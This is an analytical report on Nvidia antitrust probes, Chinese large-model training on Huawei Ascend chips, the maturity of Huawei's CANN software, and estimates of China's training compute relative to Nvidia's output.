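The French investigation of Nvidia has been slow. Silicon UK's *France Prepares Formal Nvidia Antitrust Charges* relayed a Reuters report in 2024 that the French competition authority was preparing formal charges. A year later the Autorité de la concurrence (2025) wrote that the investigation was still going on. In July 2026 Umberto Berkani, who heads its investigation services, told reporters that the investigation was nearing its end, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. His staff still had to decide whether to issue a statement of objections, the formal list of accusations to which a company can reply. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* that such a statement is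 not a finding of wrongdoing. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of turnover.

The European Commission considered a narrower software question in 2024, when it reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software distributes computing jobs among GPUs. The Commission concluded that Nvidia probably had a dominant position in data-centre GPUs, but approved the purchase without conditions because customers could choose other programs that did the same job. China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, but that case concerned the conditions of Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, rather than CUDA.

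Regulators have also begun to look at Nvidia's influence over who owns its chips. The French opinion of 2024 raised concerns about its investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia may now face an antitrust suit over the financing it arranges to help smaller cloud companies buy its chips. These companies give developers an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the arrangements may reduce concentration among chip owners while strengthening Nvidia's position among chip designers. The latest annual report of the Autorité de la concurrence (2026) treats computing power, cloud infrastructure and energy together as resources that a few companies may come to control. The authority put the subject on the agenda for a meeting of G7 competition authorities in Paris in December 2026.

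European law allows a company to hold a dominant position as long as it does not abuse it, so CUDA's popularity is not an offence in itself. A case against Nvidia would have to identify conduct that unfairly keeps rivals out. One possible target is the clause in Nvidia's CUDA licence that prohibits reverse-engineering. If a regulator made Nvidia drop it, projects such as ZLUDA would face less legal risk, and cloud companies might be more willing to offer them to customers. AMD and the other vendors would still have to write fast kernels for their own hardware and obtain the memory to build more of it.

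## Have Chinese developers trained large models on Chinese chips?

Several Chinese companies have announced large models trained on Chinese accelerators, mostly Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers elsewhere can leave Nvidia if another vendor offers better terms, but Chinese developers have a stronger motive because American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of their reach and their own government wants them to buy Chinese ones.

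These announcements cover very different achievements, from complete pre-training runs to post-training on a much smaller cluster.

| Model and date | Chinese chips | Stage | Utilisation | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | 8,192 Ascends | Pre- and post-training | Over 50% | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | About 6,000 Ascends | All stages | 30% | Huawei |
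| DeepSeek R2, 2025 | Ascends, number not known | Training attempt failed | Not known | Unnamed sources in the press |
| Zhipu's GLM-Image, January 2026 | Ascends, number not known | Whole training process | Not known | Zhipu and Huawei |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, April 2026 | Ascends, number not known | "Part" of training | Not known | Huawei |
| DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, June 2026 | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training | Not known | Shenzhen's government |
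| Meituan's LongCat-2.0, 2026 | Over 50,000, maker not named | Pre- and post-training | Not disclosed | Meituan |

Everyone who reports success in training large models on Chinese chips has an interest in the claim. Huawei sells the chips, and Zhipu and Meituan were presenting new models. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, outsiders can test what the model can do, but they can't tell from the parameters which chips the developer used to train it.

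### Huawei's Pangu models

China Telecom, a state-owned operator, said in September 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. Huawei's 2025 reports give much more detail.

*Pangu Ultra* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes a dense model, which uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. The team pre-trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), that took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half the estimate for GPT-4.

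To reach a utilisation of over 50 per cent, the team had to reduce the time chips spent waiting for each other. It had divided the model's 94 layers among groups of chips that pass data along like a production line. At first, the chips were idle for 30 per cent of the time while the line filled and emptied. Giving each group several smaller sets of layers cut this to 6.8 per cent. The team also wrote an attention kernel for the Ascend chip and changed the model's design to stop sudden jumps in the training error, which are common in models with many layers.

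Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently than dense models because they need more communication between chips, and other chips sit idle while one with a heavily used expert finishes its work. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by the same team, describes one with 718 billion parameters. Utilisation rose from 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 Ascends before the team's improvements to 30.0 per cent on about 6,000 afterwards. Throughput rose from 0.61 to 1.46 million tokens per second, an increase of about 60 per cent per chip, which agrees with the rise in utilisation.

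Much of the gain came from changes to how the chips communicated. The new software sent less data between servers, used the faster links inside each server for more of the exchange, and let the chips calculate while data was in transit. It also moved experts between chips when the load became uneven. In *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei reported that the same improvements raised utilisation for a smaller model by 35 per cent in relative terms.

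The team also designed the larger model around the chip. It simulated about 10,000 designs on the Ascend 910B, an older member of the family, and picked the one with the highest throughput. In the simulation, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15 per cent faster than an otherwise identical version with 66. The team made the matrix dimensions multiples of 256 so that, even after the software split the matrices among chips, the pieces would divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that the cube core multiplies. A developer with an existing model would have to change the model to do the same.

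DeepSeek's V3, a mixture of experts of similar size, allows a rough comparison with Nvidia hardware. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over DeepSeek's 2.7 million GPU-hours, that works out to about 34 per cent of the Nvidia chip's 16-bit peak. The true utilisation was lower, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an eight-bit format in which the chip is twice as fast. Huawei's 30 per cent, if accurate, is therefore respectable. Huawei's own engineers achieved it with a model designed for Ascend chips.

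### DeepSeek's R2 and Zhipu's GLM models

DeepSeek reportedly had much more trouble. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Ascend chips. Its unnamed sources described persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. DeepSeek has not confirmed the story.

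Huawei had published its Pangu reports only a few months earlier, so the failure probably did not mean that Ascend chips could not train a large model. DeepSeek had tuned its models and kernels closely to Nvidia's GPUs, and it could not fix Huawei's compiler or communication library as Huawei could. Software may not have been the only cause, since industry sources also complained about slow connections between the chips, which a better compiler cannot speed up.

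Zhipu, a Beijing developer on the US trade blacklist since January 2025, had more success with a smaller model. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator, and said it had done all the training on Huawei's Ascend servers with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, so the run was far smaller than the Pangu runs. Some websites later claimed that Zhipu had also trained GLM-5, its large language model of February 2026, entirely on Ascend chips. In its announcement, Zhipu made the much weaker claim that the finished model runs on Chinese chips.

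### DeepSeek V4 and the Shenzhen cluster

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, the larger Pro and the smaller Flash. Huawei said that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash but did not specify which part, as Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. His article, in the newsletter Tech Buzz China, is the most careful public attempt to check the recent Chinese claims.

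The timing and the number format both make Ascend pre-training unlikely. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an eight-bit floating-point format that the Ascend 910C does not support natively. The newer 950 series does, but Huawei had scheduled the first of these chips, the 950PR, for early 2026, when pre-training must have been nearly over. The 950DT, which has more memory and faster access to it, was not due until the last quarter of that year, according to Epoch AI. This does not prove that DeepSeek didn't use Ascend chips, because it could have trained on 910Cs in a 16-bit format, though considerably more slowly.

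According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series GPUs. Cunningham calculates that such a fleet could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training. He finds no evidence that DeepSeek used it to pre-train V4, and thinks that DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot still keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

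The clearest claim about post-training came in June, when a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the details to the Shenzhen government, which described the work as full-parameter post-training. This method adjusts every parameter, whereas a common alternative uses less compute by freezing the model and training a small set of additional parameters.

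Judged only by memory, the claim is plausible. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the parameter, its correction and the running averages that determine the next adjustment. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters therefore needs about 26 terabytes, and a thousand 910Cs have 128 terabytes. The team also had to make the backward pass work on Huawei's chips for a very large mixture of experts. But it started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained, presumably mostly on Nvidia's chips. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) called the work a leap but added that Chinese chip makers were still struggling with training.

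### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan, best known for food delivery, has made the largest claim. Its LongCat-2.0 is a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active on average. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, reports more than 35 trillion tokens of training data and describes the training run and large-scale deployment as "built entirely on AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is a group of servers joined by especially fast links.

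The usual formula gives the size of the run:

**6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

Counting only active parameters, as is correct, the run used slightly less compute than Pangu Ultra, which Huawei had trained more than a year earlier. That is about a quarter of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B and 2 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would give about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wrongly make the run look like one of the largest ever. The phrase "frontier-scale training" in the model card fits the number of parameters but not the amount of compute.

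Meituan has not published the length of the run, so Cunningham estimates it. He assumes chips of the Ascend 910B class and takes the utilisation of 30 per cent from *Pangu Ultra MoE*. He also assumes that the cluster made progress for 40 to 75 per cent of the time and lost the rest to failures, restarts and delays. His central estimate is about 1.7 million chip-days, or roughly 33 days on 50,000 chips.

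At that pace, each chip averaged about 71 trillion useful operations per second, including downtime. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs almost 400 trillion per second while running, so Meituan's cluster would have done as much useful work as about 9,000 such H100s.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the cluster was productive for 40 per cent of the time instead of 75, the run took nearly twice as long, and a utilisation of 20 per cent instead of 30 would lengthen it by a further 50 per cent. Cunningham may have been too pessimistic about lost time. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives an availability of 98.48 per cent for the previous model in the series, in a run that processed 20 trillion tokens in 30 days. With the same availability, LongCat-2.0 would have needed about a quarter less time than in the best of Cunningham's cases. An early version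 of the LongCat-2.0 model card mentions "millions of accelerator-hours", which is consistent with 1.7 million chip-days (about 41 million hours) but too vague to settle the matter.

On the day of V4's release in April, GMT8 Press relayed a Chinese report in which unnamed sources put the number of chips at 50,000 to 60,000. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that Meituan's official material gave no total and that the popular figure of 50,000 Ascend 910Cs came from the Chinese press and from guesswork. Meituan later gave a figure of "over 50K AI ASICs" in its technical blog, as quoted in eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*.

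Meituan has never publicly named the chips' maker. According to eesel AI, the technical blog doesn't use the words "domestic" or "Chinese" and refers instead to "alternative hardware platforms". XYZ Labs, however, found the phrase "domestic AI compute chips" in Meituan's official material. The two were probably reading different documents, perhaps written for different audiences. It is therefore fairly well supported that the chips are Chinese, but that Huawei was involved in the run is an inference.

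Cunningham infers the chip from its memory. Meituan wrote that its accelerators had much less memory per device than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. This suggests the 910B, which has 64, but the 910C is also a good candidate. It has 128 gigabytes split evenly between two processor dies, and a developer whose software treats each die as a separate device would describe it in the same way. Meituan's superpods also contain up to 48 machines, and 48 machines with eight 910Cs each would have 384 chips, as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system does. If Meituan counted dies, the 50,000 devices would be only 25,000 chips, but the estimate of the run's length would change little because each die is roughly comparable to a 910B.

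Keeping so many chips running was an achievement, whichever chip it was. At the failure rate that Erben and colleagues give for GPU clusters, 50,000 chips would have a hardware failure about once an hour, or nearly 800 times in 33 days. Meituan says the model's learning never went so wrong that Meituan had to return the model to an earlier state. It attributes this partly to operations that give identical results when repeated, which makes faults easier to trace, and to checks for random memory errors. Its engineers divided the work among the chips in six ways, and Meituan credits the layout of the superpods with about 30 per cent more throughput. According to the blog, the total gain was more than 35 per cent over a simple implementation.

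Meituan has not disclosed the chips' maker, the length of the run, the utilisation, the failure rate or the time lost to saving and restoring the model's state. Without those last three figures, which determine the switching cost, nobody outside the company can tell whether the run was efficient. Cunningham considers Meituan's account feasible and consistent but impossible to verify independently. He adds that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model, because researchers first test many designs and data sets at a smaller scale. Meituan's statement about "the full training run" does not cover the chips it used for those experiments.

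In outside tests, LongCat-2.0 scores about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, well below the leading models. These scores are weak evidence about the chips, since data and design also affect a model's abilities. But its training run is the best evidence so far that a company other than Huawei can pre-train a large model on Chinese hardware. Even with chips twice as productive as those in Cunningham's estimate, the 1,000-chip cluster in Shenzhen would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

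### What it is like to work with CANN

Most public complaints about CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, date from 2024 and early 2025, and McMahon collected several of them. A Huawei researcher told the Financial Times that CANN made Ascend chips "difficult and unstable to use". The intern who had found few answers online called his work on the 910B "a road full of pitfalls", and more than 400 people endorsed his post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. One commenter did not expect CANN to be mature, stable and easy to use until 2027.

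Another developer, writing in June 2024, found the documentation plentiful but disorganised. He wrote that Huawei had to optimise every public model thoroughly before it would run on Ascend chips, which was slow. Users could not help each other much either. When McMahon compared developer forums in 2025, Nvidia's had several discussions only a few days old, while the latest posts on Huawei's CANN pages were from January.

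Part of the trouble comes from how Huawei connects its Ascend chips to PyTorch. Its adapter, torch_npu, uses an interface that lets a chip maker support a device without adding code to the main PyTorch project. PyTorch's developers therefore don't automatically test their changes on Ascend chips, so an update can break the adapter without anyone noticing at first. A Huawei engineer acknowledged the problem at a PyTorch meeting in Shanghai in 2024. Users have also complained about mismatched versions and poor support for third-party extensions.

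Huawei has made up for some of this by sending teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to rewrite their CUDA training code. McMahon compares this to Nvidia's approach in CUDA's early years. The method works best for a few large customers, because Huawei can't put a team in every start-up. In 2025, an on-site team was reportedly not enough even for DeepSeek, one of the most capable customers Huawei could have.

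Huawei also supports ONNX, a common file format for finished models, which makes it easier for developers to train a model on Nvidia's GPUs and then run it on Ascend chips. This increases demand for Ascend chips, but the developers' training code is still written for CUDA and their engineers are still used to it.

In 2026, Meituan's engineers made a milder version of the old complaint, writing on their blog that the software community around their chips was less developed than the one around Nvidia's. The public response to DeepSeek's Ascend libraries was also modest. In October 2026, the Ascend version of DeepGEMM had 515 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, while the Nvidia version had 8,522, according to TechRadar. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the Nvidia version had been public for much longer. Few developers outside Huawei and some Chinese AI laboratories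 have the Ascend 950 that the new library requires.

### Is Huawei's software mature?

Outside experts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. Shan and Patel, of SemiAnalysis, wrote in October 2026 that Huawei's ecosystem "is already mature and well developed".

The case for a long lag rests largely on users' experience. According to TechRadar, Epoch AI points out that Huawei sends engineers to Baidu and Tencent to port training code and keep installations running, which customers with a mature platform should rarely need. The failure of R2 also fits this view. AI Proem's *Part 2*, a newsletter article from June 2026, argues that most Chinese laboratories do not have time to adapt their models to Huawei's chips while they launch products, raise money and keep their customers. But this evidence is dated, because most of the detailed complaints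 concern the 910B and versions of CANN from before 2026, and Huawei has since changed both the chip design and much of the software.

Shan and Patel's evidence is newer but narrower. They measured the speed of arithmetic and memory access on an Ascend 950PR, studied DeepSeek's kernels and communication library, and analysed how the chip runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These tests of single operations and inference can show that CANN lets skilled programmers use the hardware well, but not whether a cluster of thousands of chips can train for a month without losing much of its time to faults. SemiAnalysis' earlier study of Huawei and V4, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), was also about inference.

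The launch of DeepSeek's V4 is the strongest argument in Huawei's favour. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* reports that only CUDA fully supported V3 on release day, while both CUDA and CANN supported V4. AMD's platform generated one or two tokens per second. Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Huawei's engineers presented their work in a livestream within hours of the release.

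However, Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chip makers early access to V4 while withholding it from Nvidia and AMD. Huawei's support for V4 was therefore the result of weeks of preparation for one model by engineers at both companies. Huawei also announced this support for the 950DT, which customers could not yet buy. The first-day experience of a developer with an unusual new design and no such partnership would be a better test of CANN's maturity.

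The two judgements are easier to reconcile if maturity depends on the user. CANN may already be good enough for DeepSeek to build on, since DeepSeek writes its own kernels and can get help from Huawei's engineers. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028 or even 2027. For a university group or a start-up that wants to download a training program and run it, the lack of documentation, extensions and other users matters more than the speed of a well-tuned matrix multiplication.

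Cunningham estimates Huawei's disadvantage in training. By specification, Nvidia's GB300 does about five times as much arithmetic as Huawei's 950DT. In his model of a large training run, it does eight to ten times as much. The additional factor of 1.6 to 2 reflects Huawei's lower utilisation and time lost to communication and failures, so it combines the effects of hardware and software. The utilisation figure comes from Huawei's 2025 run on older chips, so it is a guess for the 950DT, and nobody has yet tested it publicly. Huawei has claimed 70 per cent fewer daily training failures and a 1.5-fold improvement in utilisation, but it did not give the starting values.

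Better evidence may come in 2027. According to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026), Huawei expects its new supernodes to be widely used for training that year and has already tuned a system of 128 Ascend 950s with DeepSeek.

DeepSeek has also been influencing the design of Huawei's future chips, according to Hess (2026) in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*. If so, DeepSeek could have a model and a chip that suit each other from the start, as the Pangu team did in 2025. Other Chinese developers would benefit to the extent that their models resemble DeepSeek's.

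## If Huawei's software matched Nvidia's, how much training compute would China gain?

If Huawei's software caught up with Nvidia's, utilisation would rise and failures would waste less time, but the number of Huawei chips and their peak speed would stay the same.

A DeepSeek test allows a rough comparison of the software and hardware gaps on one chip. The Ascend 910C delivered about 60 per cent of the H100's performance, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. On their figures, the 910C's 16-bit peak is 76 per cent of the H100's, so the chip delivered about a fifth less than the peak figures imply. If software caused all of that shortfall, fixing it would make the 910C about 27 per cent faster, but slower links between chips may explain part of it.

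### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would ship about four times as many chips, each with between six and seven times the peak speed. Huawei's total computing power would be 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's on these central estimates, and 6 per cent at the end of Epoch's ranges most favourable to Huawei.

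The main limit on Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States has barred Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling it to China since December 2024. Epoch therefore estimated Huawei's output from the number of chips that could be made with the memory from each source. The last column below applies Epoch's conversion, in which an Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8 of one.

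| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the ban, and Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

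The estimates for smuggled and Chinese HBM are the least certain. Epoch infers the amount of smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM looks too high given later reporting. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), written after the end of October, reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, has begun trial production of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, but only 20 to 30 per cent of its output works, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. Without the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's.

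Epoch's unit also overstates the 910C's value to developers who train in FP8. The chip lacks FP8 circuits, which software cannot add, so Epoch compares it with the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. For these developers, a 910C may be worth as little as 0.4 of an H100.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result with different production figures. In its median case for 2026, Huawei makes one million chips, half 910Cs and half 950s, and Nvidia makes 6.75 million. Huawei's chips would then provide under 3 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Doubling Huawei's production raises that to 4 or 5 per cent. McGuire wrote the article to argue for keeping export controls, but he included this high case, and Epoch's estimate falls between his two estimates.

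The agreement between the two estimates is only limited evidence that they are right, because both draw on the same small group of analysts and on Huawei's published plans. Estimates of Huawei's production vary widely even for 2025, which is over. The US Commerce Department gave 200,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000, according to Epoch AI's notes on its chip data. Epoch suspects that the official figure covers only chips with an entirely Chinese supply chain. Even if Huawei's compute were twice what was estimated, Nvidia would still have 13 times as much.

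Huawei itself admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The Vietnamese article *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave the same reason for having no plans to export AI chips on a large scale.

Prices have risen accordingly. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), a Reuters report from September, puts the price of an Ascend 950DT card above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 per cent more than Huawei had quoted two months earlier. For a buyer with a fixed budget, a one-third price increase cancels the benefit of raising utilisation from 30 to 40 per cent.

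Two developments could improve Huawei's position after 2026. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports that Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and that the chip has about twice the computing performance of the previous generation. Huawei has also designed its own HBM, with twice as many data connections as the current HBM4 standard, and will present it at a conference in February 2027. But unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026) calls it a research design and notes that Huawei has given no production date or manufacturing yield.

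### What better software would add

Nvidia's users are assumed here to reach 40 per cent utilisation, the middle of the usual range for language-model training. Huawei's starting point is the 30 per cent it reported for Pangu Ultra MoE. Its useful output as a share of Nvidia's is then:

**(880,000 × Huawei's utilisation) / (23 million × 40%)**

| Huawei's utilisation | Useful output compared with Nvidia's | Ascends needed for the same output at 30% |
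|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9% | 1.5 million |
| 40% | 3.8% | 2 million |
| 45% | 4.3% | 2.25 million |
| 60% | 5.7% | 3 million |

Matching Nvidia's software would raise Huawei's utilisation from 30 to 40 per cent, increasing its useful output by a third. That gain is equivalent to another 500,000 Ascends running at 30 per cent, or about 220,000 H100s running at 40 per cent. It is roughly 1 per cent of what Nvidia will ship in 2026.

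The gain equals only an extra 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, but that is still a lot of compute. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips trained models without interruption for a year in 16-bit arithmetic, the extra ten percentage points would supply about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than five times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

To reach 60 per cent utilisation, the top of the usual range, Huawei's software would have to be much better than Nvidia's. Even then, Huawei's useful output would only double, while Nvidia's lead on paper is a factor of 26. Even if every Ascend ran at peak speed all the time, Huawei would reach only 9.6 per cent of Nvidia's useful output. Combining 60 per cent utilisation with the most favourable end of Epoch's production range gives about 9 per cent.

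Nvidia's software is improving too, as its 2026 MLPerf results showed. If utilisation rose from 40 to 50 per cent on Nvidia's chips and from 30 to 40 per cent on Huawei's, Huawei's share of useful compute would rise only from 2.9 to 3.1 per cent. China would still have a third more useful compute, which would help it train a particular model but do little to help it keep up with the United States.

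Unlike new factories, better software can improve chips that are already in use. Epoch's estimates for 2024 through 2026 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. A better communication library could help most of these chips within weeks. But the 910 and 950 generations have different designs, so programmers would have to write many of the fastest kernels twice.

The table also counts every Ascend as a training chip, but Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Without it, the chips better suited to training come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The 950PR moves only 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from memory, less than half as much as the 950DT. Its peak computing speed is also modest, though, so the ratio between the two is close to the H100's, and slow memory alone doesn't rule out training on it. If good kernels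 made that practical, the pool of training chips would grow by about three-quarters, so software might add more than one would estimate from the utilisation figures.

Epoch estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory to grow from about 3 times to 9 times. Together, these gaps would make Nvidia's total output of computing power in 2028 about 100 times Huawei's. Software that doubled the useful compute from Huawei's chips would still help, but the gain would be small compared with that gap. The 100-fold figure excludes smuggled HBM. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much as Chinese makers supplied, which Epoch considers implausible, its output in 2028 would reach about 11 per cent of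 Nvidia's.

### From a national total to a training run

China could have enough chips in total for a frontier training run but no developer able to carry one out, because a run needs its chips in one place and under one organisation's control. Cunningham estimates that Meituan's 50,000 chips took about 33 days at 30 per cent utilisation to train LongCat-2.0, a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The same cluster would need ten times as long for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 50 times as long for one the size of Grok 4's.

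| Size of the run | Days at 30% | Days at 40% | Days at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (LongCat-2.0) | 33 | 25 | 17 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 330 | 248 | 165 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 1,650 | 1,238 | 825 |

With software as good as Nvidia's, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on this cluster would take about eight months instead of 11. That could make the run worth doing, if the model would otherwise be out of date by the time it was finished. A run of Grok 4's size would take nearly three and a half years instead of four and a half, which is still too long to be useful. For that run, a developer would need many more chips or much faster ones.

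The newer Ascend 950DT is faster than the chips Meituan probably used. A developer would need about 430,000 of them to deliver 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, 30 per cent utilisation and no lost time. Epoch expects Huawei to make only 320,000 in 2026. If better software raised utilisation to 40 per cent, the run would need about 320,000 chips, so a customer could just manage it by buying Huawei's entire production for the year. The largest runs of mid-2026 may have used five times as much compute as Grok 4.

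No customer is likely to get such a share. DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei accelerators are about 1 per cent of the number that Huawei will make in 2026. Huawei is ByteDance's largest Chinese supplier of AI chips, according to The Standard, but ByteDance also has to serve hundreds of millions of users. Blablová and Rahman considered this fragmentation a serious obstacle in 2025, when dozens of Chinese developers were competing for the available Ascend chips. The Chinese government could direct chips to one or two developers and leave the others without, which would increase the size of the largest Chinese training run more than any improvement in software.

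A single cluster of several hundred thousand Ascends would also be hard to run. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, so the 320,000-chip run would need about 40 SuperPoDs. Within Nvidia's 72-chip racks, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide this across thousands of chips, as Epoch AI explains, so data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Software has to assign work so that the heaviest traffic stays between neighbouring chips. Good software is therefore more valuable to Huawei than the utilisation of a small cluster would suggest, but also harder to write.

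### Smaller runs and efficient designs

A Chinese developer may not need a training run as large as Grok 4's. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, and Western commentators have called it frontier-class. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the figure for LongCat-2.0, and estimates the pre-training compute at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual formula gives slightly less, about 2.2 × 10²⁵. Either figure is around a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

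Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model of this size in about 49 days. His range is 33 to 146 days, depending on utilisation and time lost to failures. Finishing in 90 days would require about 27,000 chips, and finishing in 30 days would require 81,000. With 50,000 Nvidia GB300s, the same training could in theory take about five days. DeepSeek's 16,000 accelerators would take about five months if they were all 950DTs and were used for nothing else.

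These estimates are for chips that were only due to go on sale in the last quarter of 2026. They also rest on a guess about how many tokens Moonshot used to train K3, and if it used twice as many, every figure would double. But they make it hard to argue that Huawei's hardware rules out a strong model. Software matters a great deal at this scale, because utilisation and reliability account for most of the difference between 33 and 146 days.

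Efficient designs also help Nvidia's customers. An American developer that adopts Moonshot's methods can train a similar model in a tenth of the chip time, or use the same methods in a much larger run. The size of that advantage depends on how much extra compute still improves a well-designed model. If it improves the model only a little, China's chip shortage matters less than the 26-to-1 ratio would lead one to expect. But if the improvement is large, efficient designs let Chinese developers reach last year's frontier with relatively little compute while they fall further behind the current one.

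### What else uses the chips

The run times above depend heavily on failures. With Cunningham's most pessimistic allowance for lost time, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 620 days instead of 330. At the availability that Meituan reported for its previous model, it would take about 250 days. Reliable operation thus saves at least as much time as raising utilisation from 30 to 40 per cent. Reliability is also harder to maintain in larger clusters. At the failure rate that Erben and colleagues give for GPU clusters, 320,000 chips would have a hardware failure about every nine minutes.

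Experiments before the final run use more compute than the run itself. If the final run is a fifth of the total, as Cunningham suggests it may be, developing a model of K3's size would occupy 50,000 Ascend 950DTs for about eight months instead of seven weeks. Cunningham similarly thinks 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class, available for much of a year, could support a mainly Chinese-made programme of this size.

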